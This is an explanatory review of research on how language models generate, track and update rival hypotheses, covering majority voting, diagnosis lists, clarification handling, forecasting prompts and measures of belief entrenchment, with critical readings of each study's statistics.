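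Arithmetic explains much of this. If 60 traces give a wrong answer and 40 give the right one, the right traces win only if their average weight is more than 1.5 times that of the wrong ones, and confidence scores rarely differ that much. Filtering can remove most of the 60 at once, but it can also remove most of the 40 if the model is more confident in its mistakes. Althoubi found such a reversal in a formula that combined six signals for Qwen3-8B. A more probable answer token counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on.

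Confidence is more dependable for saving computation. DeepConf can generate 16 complete traces, use them to set a confidence threshold, and then stop any new trace that falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer has enough of the vote. This used up to 84.7% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 while keeping or improving accuracy. Ding estimated that simply stopping at a consensus would have cut samples by 60% with no increase in errors. Both methods use the least computation on questions where the traces agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

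### What the winning answer leaves out

Some companies have built parallel reasoning into their products. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, published in August 2025, describes a mode that generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Unlike in a simple vote, the lines of thought can influence one another. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025), published that December, attributes the next version's benchmark results to exploring "multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Neither announcement explains how the system chooses between hypotheses or compares the system with a single trace of the same total length, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

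Anthropic sampled separate traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and chose an answer either by majority vote or with a model trained to score them. The 84.8% on GPQA was achieved with the scoring model and as much computation as 256 samples. Accuracy with the scoring model kept rising after accuracy with the majority vote had levelled off. Anthropic did not include parallel sampling in the product it released.

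When a product shows only the winning answer, the user can't tell how close the vote was. "The backup" could have won by 20 votes to none or by 11 to six. An engineer who knew that the renewal job got six votes might check its schedule before moving the backup. The vote shares are not reliable probabilities, but the runner-up still gives the engineer a specific alternative to test.

When the vote is wrong, one of the losing answers is fairly often right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 traces from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one trace had the right answer in 43% of cases. Having the same model reason more rarely changed the result, but having it write programs worked better. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed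 from the vote, switching to the programs' answer corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong.

The vote split is easy to show when answers are numbers or option letters. For open-ended explanations, someone first has to decide which ones count as the same answer. "The backup uses too much memory" and "the server runs out of memory at 2:10" could count as one hypothesis or two, and that choice can change which explanation gets the most votes.

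## Prompting a model to hold several hypotheses

A vote combines hypotheses from separate traces, none of which compares them. A user can instead ask the model to compare hypotheses within one trace, with a prompt such as "List five possible causes before you answer". Writing the list is easy for a model, but using it is harder, especially when new evidence arrives.

Listing hypotheses means writing them down, while tracking them means keeping the list up to date. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta, describe four operations that tracking needs in *Clarification Is Not Correction*: representing the plausible hypotheses, noting what is unresolved, updating on evidence, and discarding what the evidence contradicts. Here is how a model might track the causes of the nightly website crash:

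| New evidence | Remaining causes | Unresolved | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site goes down at 2:10 every night | Backup, renewal job, full disk, traffic | Disk space, traffic, job schedules | None |
| The disk is only 60% full | Backup, renewal job, traffic | Traffic, job schedules | Full disk |
| Traffic is flat all night | Backup, renewal job | Job schedules | Traffic |
| The renewal job runs only on Sundays | Backup | Whether the site stays up without a backup | Renewal job |

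A prompt that asks for a list of causes covers only the four names in the first row. The prompt in *MedClarify* (2026), a diagnostic system that asks follow-up questions, comes closer to tracking. It asks the model to use the answers so far to name five specific diseases, give each a confidence score, and try to rule out diseases from its previous list. The prompt sets the score for any "possible diagnosis" at 0.6 to 0.9, so several diseases can have 0.7 at once, and the scores work better as a ranking than as probabilities.

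### What models do by default

Without such instructions, models often stay with an early idea. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 120 real bugs from distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). Given an incident report and the source code, each agent had to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, found 86.1% of the faulty files on average but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks.

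The researchers call a common failure "tunnel vision". In one case, the incident report emphasised the quorum component, and agents often narrowed their search to the quorum folder. The faulty file was outside that folder, so their keyword searches couldn't find it, and they built a coherent explanation from the wrong code.

Of the 124 runs that the researchers traced, 98 ended with a diagnosis in the first two source files the agent had opened. An agent that opens the right file early has no reason to look elsewhere, so this doesn't prove tunnel vision. The paper's counts imply that 71 of those 98 runs succeeded, compared with 9 of the 26 that ended elsewhere. The 27 runs that ended in the first two files and failed are better evidence of tunnel vision. Most of the 124 runs used software that the researchers had paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the counts are weak evidence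 about the newest models.

Telling a model to keep looking for other diagnoses may not be enough to make it find them. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on consultations in which the patient had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms opened the consultation about twice as often as the other one, although the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis. When a patient has both conditions, a model that treats every pair of diagnoses as competing explanations will wrongly count evidence for one against the other.

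A correct diagnosis doesn't show that a model handled the alternatives well. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), all 32 models scored lowest on reasoning about alternative diagnoses, on average 23 percentage points below their diagnostic accuracy. But the automated scores for this component are less reliable, because experts agree less about which alternatives belong on a list than about the main diagnosis.

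### When the user corrects the first interpretation

Lin and colleagues studied what happens when a model's first interpretation is wrong. Their main experiments used 290 short dialogues about writing, planning and coding, in which the user makes an ambiguous request and later clarifies it. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", then explains that the readers are engineers who need to know why a launch failed. A model that had assumed a board meeting might add the technical causes but keep the upbeat tone of a board paper.

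The researchers gave two models equivalent information in different orders and measured how often the final answer did what the user wanted:

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous turn came first. The clarification came last in that condition, so a simple preference for recent text should have helped, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other effects of order.

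They attribute the failures to the model settling on one interpretation too early and then patching its work instead of redoing it. To test this, they had a judge score "contamination", or how much of the rejected interpretation remained in the final answer. If leftover assumptions caused the drop in success, contamination should have been highest when the ambiguous turn came first, but this pattern did not hold consistently in both models.

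Coding had the worst results. With the ambiguous turn first, the models succeeded on 24.4% of coding tasks, 37.5% of planning tasks and 69.3% of writing tasks, and contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing. Lin and colleagues argue that an early assumption in a program becomes part of its interfaces and data structures, where it is harder to remove than a phrase in a memo. That is plausible, but these figures cover only one order of turns, so the coding tasks may have been harder to begin with. The models also acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%, while in writing tasks they revised more often than they acknowledged. This difference supports the explanation better than the success rates do.

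Asking the models to reason step by step raised success only slightly, from 43.2% with the plain dialogue to 44.3%. In a separate analysis, the models explicitly committed to the wrong interpretation in only 7.5% of their written reasoning, and none of the final answers was contaminated by it, so any failures in that sample must have had another cause. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning distracts the model, but they did not test this.

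Compressing the dialogue can also obscure what is unresolved. When models summarised ambiguous dialogues, 62.5% of the summaries presented the open question as settled. Having the model keep a written record of a single current interpretation raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.295.

### More hypotheses, or better ways to drop them

The obvious remedy is to have the model keep several interpretations. Lin and colleagues varied the number and found opposite trends in the two models:

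| Interpretations kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 5.0% |

Every figure is far below the 43.2% for the plain dialogue, and the paper doesn't explain why keeping one interpretation would reduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's success to 4.7%. The instructions may have disrupted the answers, or these runs may have used harder tasks. I would not use the table to choose a number of hypotheses, but it shows that a longer list can lower one model's success while raising another's.

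Prompts for several hypotheses also produced the most contamination, at 1.029 compared with 0.177 for the plain dialogue. Lin and colleagues conclude that a list lets rejected interpretations persist unless the model removes them. Alternatively, the judge may have counted the list itself as contamination, since a list of interpretations has to mention the wrong ones.

An instruction to discard hypotheses looked more promising. In what the researchers call an explicit rollback, they told the model after the clarification to abandon its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. They also compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request:

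| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase: resolve the ambiguity, then write the answer afresh | 0% | 0 |

The zeros for wrong commitments are nearly true by definition, because a model that asks a question hasn't yet chosen an interpretation in writing. The difference in contamination between the last two policies is more informative, because it suggests that a model can ask the right question and still build on its first guess after receiving the reply.

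These tests were probably very small, since the rollback percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes in 40 attempts, and 27.3% would fit 3 cases in 11. Lin and colleagues describe them as checks of the mechanism, not as a general solution. Both models in the study come from the same family, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own.

### Reasons for yes and reasons for no

Forecasting doesn't need a judge, because researchers can score each probability against what happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended.

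These are the prompts most relevant to holding several hypotheses, plus two that ask for base rates. A negative change means a better Brier score.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | List reasons why the event is likely and unlikely | −0.009 |
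| Premortem | Imagine that it happened and that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Scenarios | Imagine different ways it could happen or not happen | −0.007 |
| Self-consistency | Write three answers in one reply and find the most consistent | +0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | State a starting probability and update it repeatedly | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers, assess them and pick one | +0.033 |

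In the main analysis, only the two largest changes, both for the worse, were statistically significant. Prompting for reasons for and against may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The base-rate prompts did slightly better, and their improvement was statistically significant in a simpler test that ignored differences between questions and models. Similarly, human forecasters' use of comparison classes predicted their accuracy better than their weighing of opposing considerations did.

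The five-candidate prompt did substantial harm. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and always answering 50% would give 0.25, so a loss of 0.033 removes nearly all of their advantage over a forecaster who knows nothing.

One reason may be that the five candidates are estimates rather than rival explanations. If a model proposes 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% and then picks one, it discards the information in the other four. The Bayesian prompt has a different weakness because it gave the model no new evidence between updates. The model could only update on facts it recalled, and it may have counted overlapping facts more than once.

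Both prompts also made forecasts more extreme. The average distance from 50% was 17.5 percentage points with the five-candidate prompt and 19.9 with the Bayesian one, compared with 13.4 with the plain request. This extremity can't be the whole explanation, because asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50% and slightly improved the Brier score.

Schoenegger and colleagues then tried longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A "Yes vs. No" prompt with several steps raised the Brier score by 0.004, and a prompt combining base rates, pros and cons, premortems and scenarios lowered it by 0.009, but neither change was significant. In another prompt, expert human forecasters told the model to think of two or three related statements and estimate the odds of the event if each were true. This prompt made the score significantly worse, raising it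 by 0.023.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may use the same instructions better. Some questions also left little to reason about, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later.

### A single diagnosis or a ranked list

A model asked for several diagnoses can score higher just because it has more guesses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 4,293 written reports of brain scans. Its accuracy was 87.1% when the prompt asked for one diagnosis and 97.6% when it asked for three, but a correct diagnosis counted wherever it appeared among the three.

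Comparing the single answer with the first item on the list is fairer. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended medical questions in both formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.20% right with a single answer, and its lists contained the right answer 68.46% of the time. The lists had a mean reciprocal rank of 58.85%, a measure that gives full credit for a right answer in first place, half for second, a third for third, and so on.

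These figures put a lower limit on how often Gemini's first item was right. A right answer lower in the list gets at most half credit, so the first item was right at least 2 × 58.85 − 68.46 = 49.24% of the time, which makes it at least as accurate as Gemini's single answer. The small model Qwen3-4B got 47.2% right with a single answer, but its mean reciprocal rank with a list was 40.5%. Its first item can't have been right more often than that, so asking for a list made its first choice less accurate.

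Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to give one diagnosis. When they asked it for three, the accuracy of its first choice fell from 50% to 42%. In a version also trained to state its confidence, accuracy fell from 55% to 32%. These models had not been trained to write lists, but that explains only part of the loss, since versions trained to give three diagnoses were right on their first choice only 42% and 43% of the time.

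Whether or not a list of hypotheses improves the model's own choice, it may help a human reader less than an argument for one answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists and 20 cases, randomly assigning the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. A list of five diagnoses raised the radiologists' accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over working alone, which could be due to chance. A step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis raised it by 12.2 points.

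When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for a wrong diagnosis without an explanation. The list's first item was wrong in only seven cases, and the other formats were wrong in fewer, so differences between cases could explain some of the gap. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that seeing alternatives makes doctors more sceptical of the top suggestion.

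### Tracking rivals by asking questions

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments, because it compares listing rival hypotheses with gathering evidence about them. The researchers took 100 solved problems from technical forums, such as faults in pumps and other machines. Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed each problem, and in some conditions it could ask questions. Another instance of the model played the user and could see details from the forum but not the solution.

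An automatic evaluator scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it identified the right component and failure, and about 50 meant it identified only the right general area. The evaluator also scored every other cause the method had recorded. The best of these scores shows how well the method would have done if it had always picked the best cause on its list.

| Method | Causes recorded | Questions asked | Best recorded cause | Final diagnosis |
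|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 4.3 | 0 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Compare rival causes, then answer | 4.5 | 0 | 81.0 | 67.5 |
| Ask up to five questions | 4.5 | 5.0 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Search a tree of possible causes | 21.0 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Track rivals and ask about them | 9.0 | 5.2 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Comparing rival hypotheses without new evidence improved the score by only 0.2 points. The tree search recorded the most causes but had the worst final diagnoses, which scored 22.5 points below the best cause on its list. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because the right cause can be on the list even when nothing in the dialogue identifies it. But the method also asked few questions, so it had little evidence for choosing among its many hypotheses.

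The tracking system divides the work among several calls to the model:

1. One call interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis.
2. Another lists possible causes, gives each a weight and updates the weights after every informative answer.
3. A third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause, and asks a question that could separate it from a rival.
4. If the interviewer's diagnosis differs from the one based on the list, the system keeps the interviewer's unless a specific observation supports the change and passes a separate check.

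The system updates the weights as follows, where "fit" is how well a cause explains the new answer:

new weight = (old weight × fit) ÷ (sum of old weight × fit over all causes)

Suppose the backup has a weight of 40% and three rival causes have 20% each. If an answer fits the backup twice as well as the others, the backup's weight rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. In this system, one answer can favour a cause over another by at most two to one. This limit keeps a vague reply from shifting the weights too much, but even proof that the renewal job wasn't running would only halve that job's weight relative to the backup's.

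The weights turned out to matter little. Marozzo and Liò removed one component at a time and measured the final score:

| Component removed | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2 |
| Weight updates | 78.5 |
| Adding new causes | 76.5 |
| Final check | 76.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 75.0 |
| Search for contrary observations | 74.0 |
| Structured list and investigation | 72.8 |

Looking for evidence against the leading cause added over five points, while updating the numbers added less than one. Adding new causes during the dialogue mattered most for the quality of the list. Without this step, the list's best score fell from 89.2 to 79.3. A model that works from a fixed list may choose from it even when every item is wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five leading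 models still chose one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time.

The tracking system asked about as many questions as the method with a five-question limit, so the number of questions can't explain its seven-point lead. It also beat a method that combined reasoning with questions but had no tracked list (72.8). The two confidence intervals overlap, though, and the tracking system makes many more calls to the model, so part of its advantage could come from extra computation.

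Gemini served as the investigator, the user and the evaluator, which could also have favoured answers in its own style. Marozzo and Liò partly addressed this by replacing the investigator with GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5. The tracking system still led the reasoning-and-questions method, by 6.2 and 7.7 points, but Gemini continued to play the user and score the results.

Even with tracking, a bad first idea could still mislead the system. In ten cases, the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess to the user's description. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the wrong guess twice. Marozzo and Liò did not test whether the system's weights match how often each cause is right, so a weight of 57% may not mean a 57% chance.

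## Whether beliefs move with the evidence

A model that tracks rival hypotheses can update its probabilities after every new fact and still favour whichever hypothesis it started with. The probabilities can reveal this, but counting hedges or alternatives in the trace won't. If a model is open to evidence, its current belief alone should not let us predict whether its next belief will be higher or lower.

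Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that the backup is causing the nightly crash, and is about to learn whether the site stayed up on a night without a backup. If the backup is the cause, the site certainly stayed up. If something else is the cause, assume the site had a one-in-six chance of staying up.

1. The chance that the site stayed up is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.
2. If it stayed up, the backup's probability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%.
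3. If it went down, the backup's probability falls to zero.
4. The average later belief is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0% = 40%, the same as the present one.

The engineer's belief is sure to change, but the possible rise and the possible fall balance exactly. The same is true of any evidence. The expected later belief is a sum over every result e that could turn up:

sum over e of P(e) × P(backup | e) = sum over e of P(backup and e) = P(backup)

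The last step works because exactly one of the results will occur. An engineer who expected the check to raise the backup's probability on average would already have a reason to raise it. The probability before the check should therefore equal the average expected after it, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

One change of belief can't show a violation, since a rise from 70% to 80% may be just what the evidence deserves. Over many questions, though, a researcher can fit a straight line:

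change in belief = constant + slope × starting belief

For a rational reasoner, the slope should be zero. Suppose beliefs of 70% move on average to 80%, and beliefs of 30% move on average to 20%. The changes, +10 and −10 points, differ by 20, and the starting beliefs differ by 40, so the slope is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A positive slope indicates belief entrenchment, a tendency for further reasoning to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they do when new evidence has too much influence. The slope can't detect a bias that affects every belief equally. If all beliefs rose by 10 points, the slope would be zero even though the direction of change was perfectly predictable.

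### Entrenchment in six models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this slope to test GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, but all six were prompted to think step by step. GPT-4o also judged the traces, giving a probability after each step.

Some questions asked for forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. Others were about opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The rest asked whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models received no special prompt, a prompt to consider that they might be wrong, or a prompt to argue only for their existing belief.

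The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question. These are averages across the six models, calculated from the paper's individual scores:

| Prompt | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider being wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The scores look small, but each covers only one step. The average score for forecasts is 0.037, which means a gap of 40 percentage points between two beliefs grows by about 1.5 points per step. If the gap kept growing by the same proportion for ten steps, beliefs of 70% and 30% would end up near 79% and 21%.

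On forecasts, the prompts had the expected effects. On paper reviews, the one-sided prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, but it produced all three negative scores among these 54 combinations. He and colleagues report an overall average of 0.086 for paper reviews instead of the 0.057 that their individual scores give, apparently because they counted the negative scores as positive.

They also had two copies of a model debate each question from opposite sides. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores was clearly different from zero. On paper reviews, the average score was 0.143, higher than without a debate. Debate steps may be longer than steps in an ordinary trace, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, text that argues both sides evidently doesn't guarantee balanced updating.

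More entrenched set-ups made less accurate forecasts. Those with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, while those with an entrenchment score around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The researchers say that entrenchment harms accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across a small number of set-ups. Some of these told the model to ignore opposing arguments, which could lower accuracy with or without entrenchment. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show the same link for paper reviews.

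DeepSeek-R1 was significantly less entrenched than the others. The result for one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning training was the cause, but *DERELAB* (2026) found a similar difference within Qwen3-32B. It tested whether models revise conclusions when new facts override them, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, the bias nearly disappeared on one of the two problem types.

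### What can distort the score

The martingale property concerns what a reasoner itself expects, while the slope is measured from what happens across real questions. The two match only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose a model says 70% about events that happen 90% of the time, and 30% about events that happen 10% of the time. If it reasons its way to the correct figures, the slope is 40 ÷ 40 = 1. That is twice the slope in the example of entrenchment, yet the model has become more accurate. Similarly, a model that starts out overconfident and corrects itself gets a negative slope.

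This could explain part of He and colleagues' result, since they found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If the positive slopes came only from reasoning correcting cautious starting beliefs, we would expect higher scores to go with better forecasts, but they went with worse ones.

Measurement error pushes the slope the other way. If the judge happens to rate a starting belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't moved. Suppose true beliefs never change and have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and the ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured slope is then −10² ÷ (20² + 10²) = −0.2, which is much larger in size than the scores in the table. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*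 (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this bias can make a perfectly rational reasoner look as if it overreacts. Independent errors would therefore have hidden entrenchment in He and colleagues' study rather than created it. But their judge rated all the steps of a trace in one pass, so its errors at neighbouring steps may largely have cancelled out.

A harder problem is that the study measured the judge's belief, not necessarily the model's. The prompt told the judge to give its own estimate as an independent observer, starting before the first step. If a model settles on an answer before it writes anything and the judge only gradually comes to agree, the judge's probabilities will drift in one direction even though the model's belief hasn't changed. Two human raters' estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, which suggests that people and the judge read the traces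 similarly but doesn't show that either identified what the model believed. The safest reading is that the traces tended to strengthen a reader's initial leaning.

### When new data arrive

In He and colleagues' experiments, the models reasoned without gathering new evidence. Akke and colleagues instead gave five leading models, including GPT-5.4, new evidence as they worked. The models chose batches of experiments from large sets of options, such as variants of a protein, saw the results, and chose again. Another model read the traces and estimated how likely each option was to belong to the best candidate.

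After correction for measurement error, the slope was negative for every model, which means the models overreacted to the data. Beliefs moved most after the first batch, when a few noisy results replaced most of what the model had believed before. Removing the chemical names and descriptions from the prompt made little difference.

The researchers confirmed this with a second test, which compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the square of the change in probability, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p × (1 − p). For a rational reasoner, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. The engineer's belief starts at 40%, with an uncertainty of 0.24, and rises or falls by 40 points, so the movement is 0.16. Its uncertainty afterwards is either 0.16 or zero, an average of 0.08, which is also a fall of 0.16. The models' beliefs moved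 more than their uncertainty fell, as happens when a reasoner swings back and forth without learning much.

The reasoning models' traces mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but the strength of that stated intention did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen experiments were. The models mostly picked candidates close to those already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues think the intention was sincere and the models were bad at carrying it out. Whether or not that is right, a reader who took the traces at face value would have overestimated how widely the models searched.

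Models can also underreact. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent whose strategy it had to infer. Its internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but by too little later. So models don't seem to be consistently biased in one direction. They can hold more firmly to a view when they have only their own arguments, overreact to the first few results, and respond too weakly after a long interaction. These studies differ too much in models and methods to establish exactly when each happens.

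### A forecaster with a written state of belief

Forecasting is a good place to study updating, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model reasons. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an agent that searches the web and keeps a written record of its beliefs. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model reads the history, rewrites the record and either chooses a search or submits its forecast. Despite the name, the model updates the probability by judgement rather than by a formula.

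One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It did not. This was one of five runs:

| Step | Probability | Latest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | None |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | A US executive order had changed the name, and Google Maps had followed |
| 3–8 | 65% | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 | 65% | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images |
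| 10 | 28% | Sites with fixed images take years to update |

The agent changed its mind for specific reasons, and its final forecast was on the right side of 50%, but its forecast moved a lot along the way. A rational reasoner that starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, and its expected total movement can't exceed that. The agent's total movement, the sum of its squared changes, was 0.45² + 0.60² + 0.37², or about 0.70. This run shows how a forecaster can respond to every new finding and still overreact. It doesn't prove a general tendency, because any single run can exceed the average and Murphy chose this one as an illustration.

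Murphy tested the record's value by removing it, while the agent kept the same search tools and its full history. The test used 400 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Half were market questions, which come from prediction platforms, and half were dataset questions about series such as share prices. The measure was the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale where higher is better:

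Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The record raised the overall index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4 it made no clear difference (−0.4). Murphy left out an apparently large gain for Kimi K2.5 because, without the record, that model submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its runs on market questions, and the missing forecasts counted as 50%.

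Nearly all of the gain came from market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these without the record and 84.2 with it (a fall in Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025). The price alone scored 81.5, so without the record the agent searched several times and produced a worse forecast than the one in its prompt. The record also reduced the typical spread between separate runs from 9 points to 3. The record may have worked partly by keeping the agent from abandoning a good starting estimate. Murphy suggests that it might also have led to better searches, but could not test this.

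In a smaller test, the agent scored 2.4 points higher when it kept only its latest record and search result than when it kept the full history, though the difference could be due to chance. A version that calculated its updates with Bayes' rule, using the model's estimates of how well each finding fitted the event, was less accurate than the model's own judgement. Prompts for explicit Bayesian updating also made forecasts worse in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments.

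*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) shows more directly that revisions can improve forecasts. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the average Brier score of one of its agents improved from 0.200 at its first recorded belief to 0.160 at its last. The agent also improved on two other question sets, but very little in the last quarter of its research.

### Combining evidence and recognising uncertainty

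Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave all their models the same news sources and market prices, so differences in searching could not affect the results. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sport. For 100 events, a language model also rated the reasoning behind the forecasts from 1 to 5. This table combines two of the five ratings with results for all the events:

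| Forecaster | Combining evidence | Recognising uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 3.94 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.66 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.75 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.74 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.87 | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.187 | 0.069 |

GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores differed by 0.95 points for combining evidence but by only 0.20 for recognising uncertainty. Human raters checked 170 predictions, and their scores differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average, so the 0.95-point gap is probably real but the 0.20-point gap may not be. Gemini's reasoning acknowledged uncertainty about as well as GPT-5's, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Similarly, tentative language in human forecasters' rationales was an unreliable sign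 of accuracy.

However, the ratings don't explain calibration well. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ECE of the five models but the second-lowest rating for combining evidence. Five models are also too few to show that combining evidence better causes better forecasts, especially since GPT-5 is stronger than the others in many ways.

The models often gave less extreme probabilities than the market, even when they were shown the market price. Llama 4 Scout, for example, gave hesitant forecasts for outcomes that the market priced as nearly certain. Yang and colleagues show this only for outcomes that happened, where a higher probability always looks better in hindsight, but caution can still be an error. The models' forecasts became more accurate as events approached, but market prices improved faster. Several models beat the market when the outcome was far off but fell behind it in the final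 hours.

### Models and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, whom Tetlock and Mellers first identified in the 2011–2015 tournament. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

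The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it. Because Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for information and combines forecasts from several models, its rank is a poor measure of how well a single trace weighs evidence.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts came from one exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), the company adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the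 comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

These objections matter more to the claim that AI has caught up with the best people can do than to the narrower claim that it has matched what these people did in 2024.

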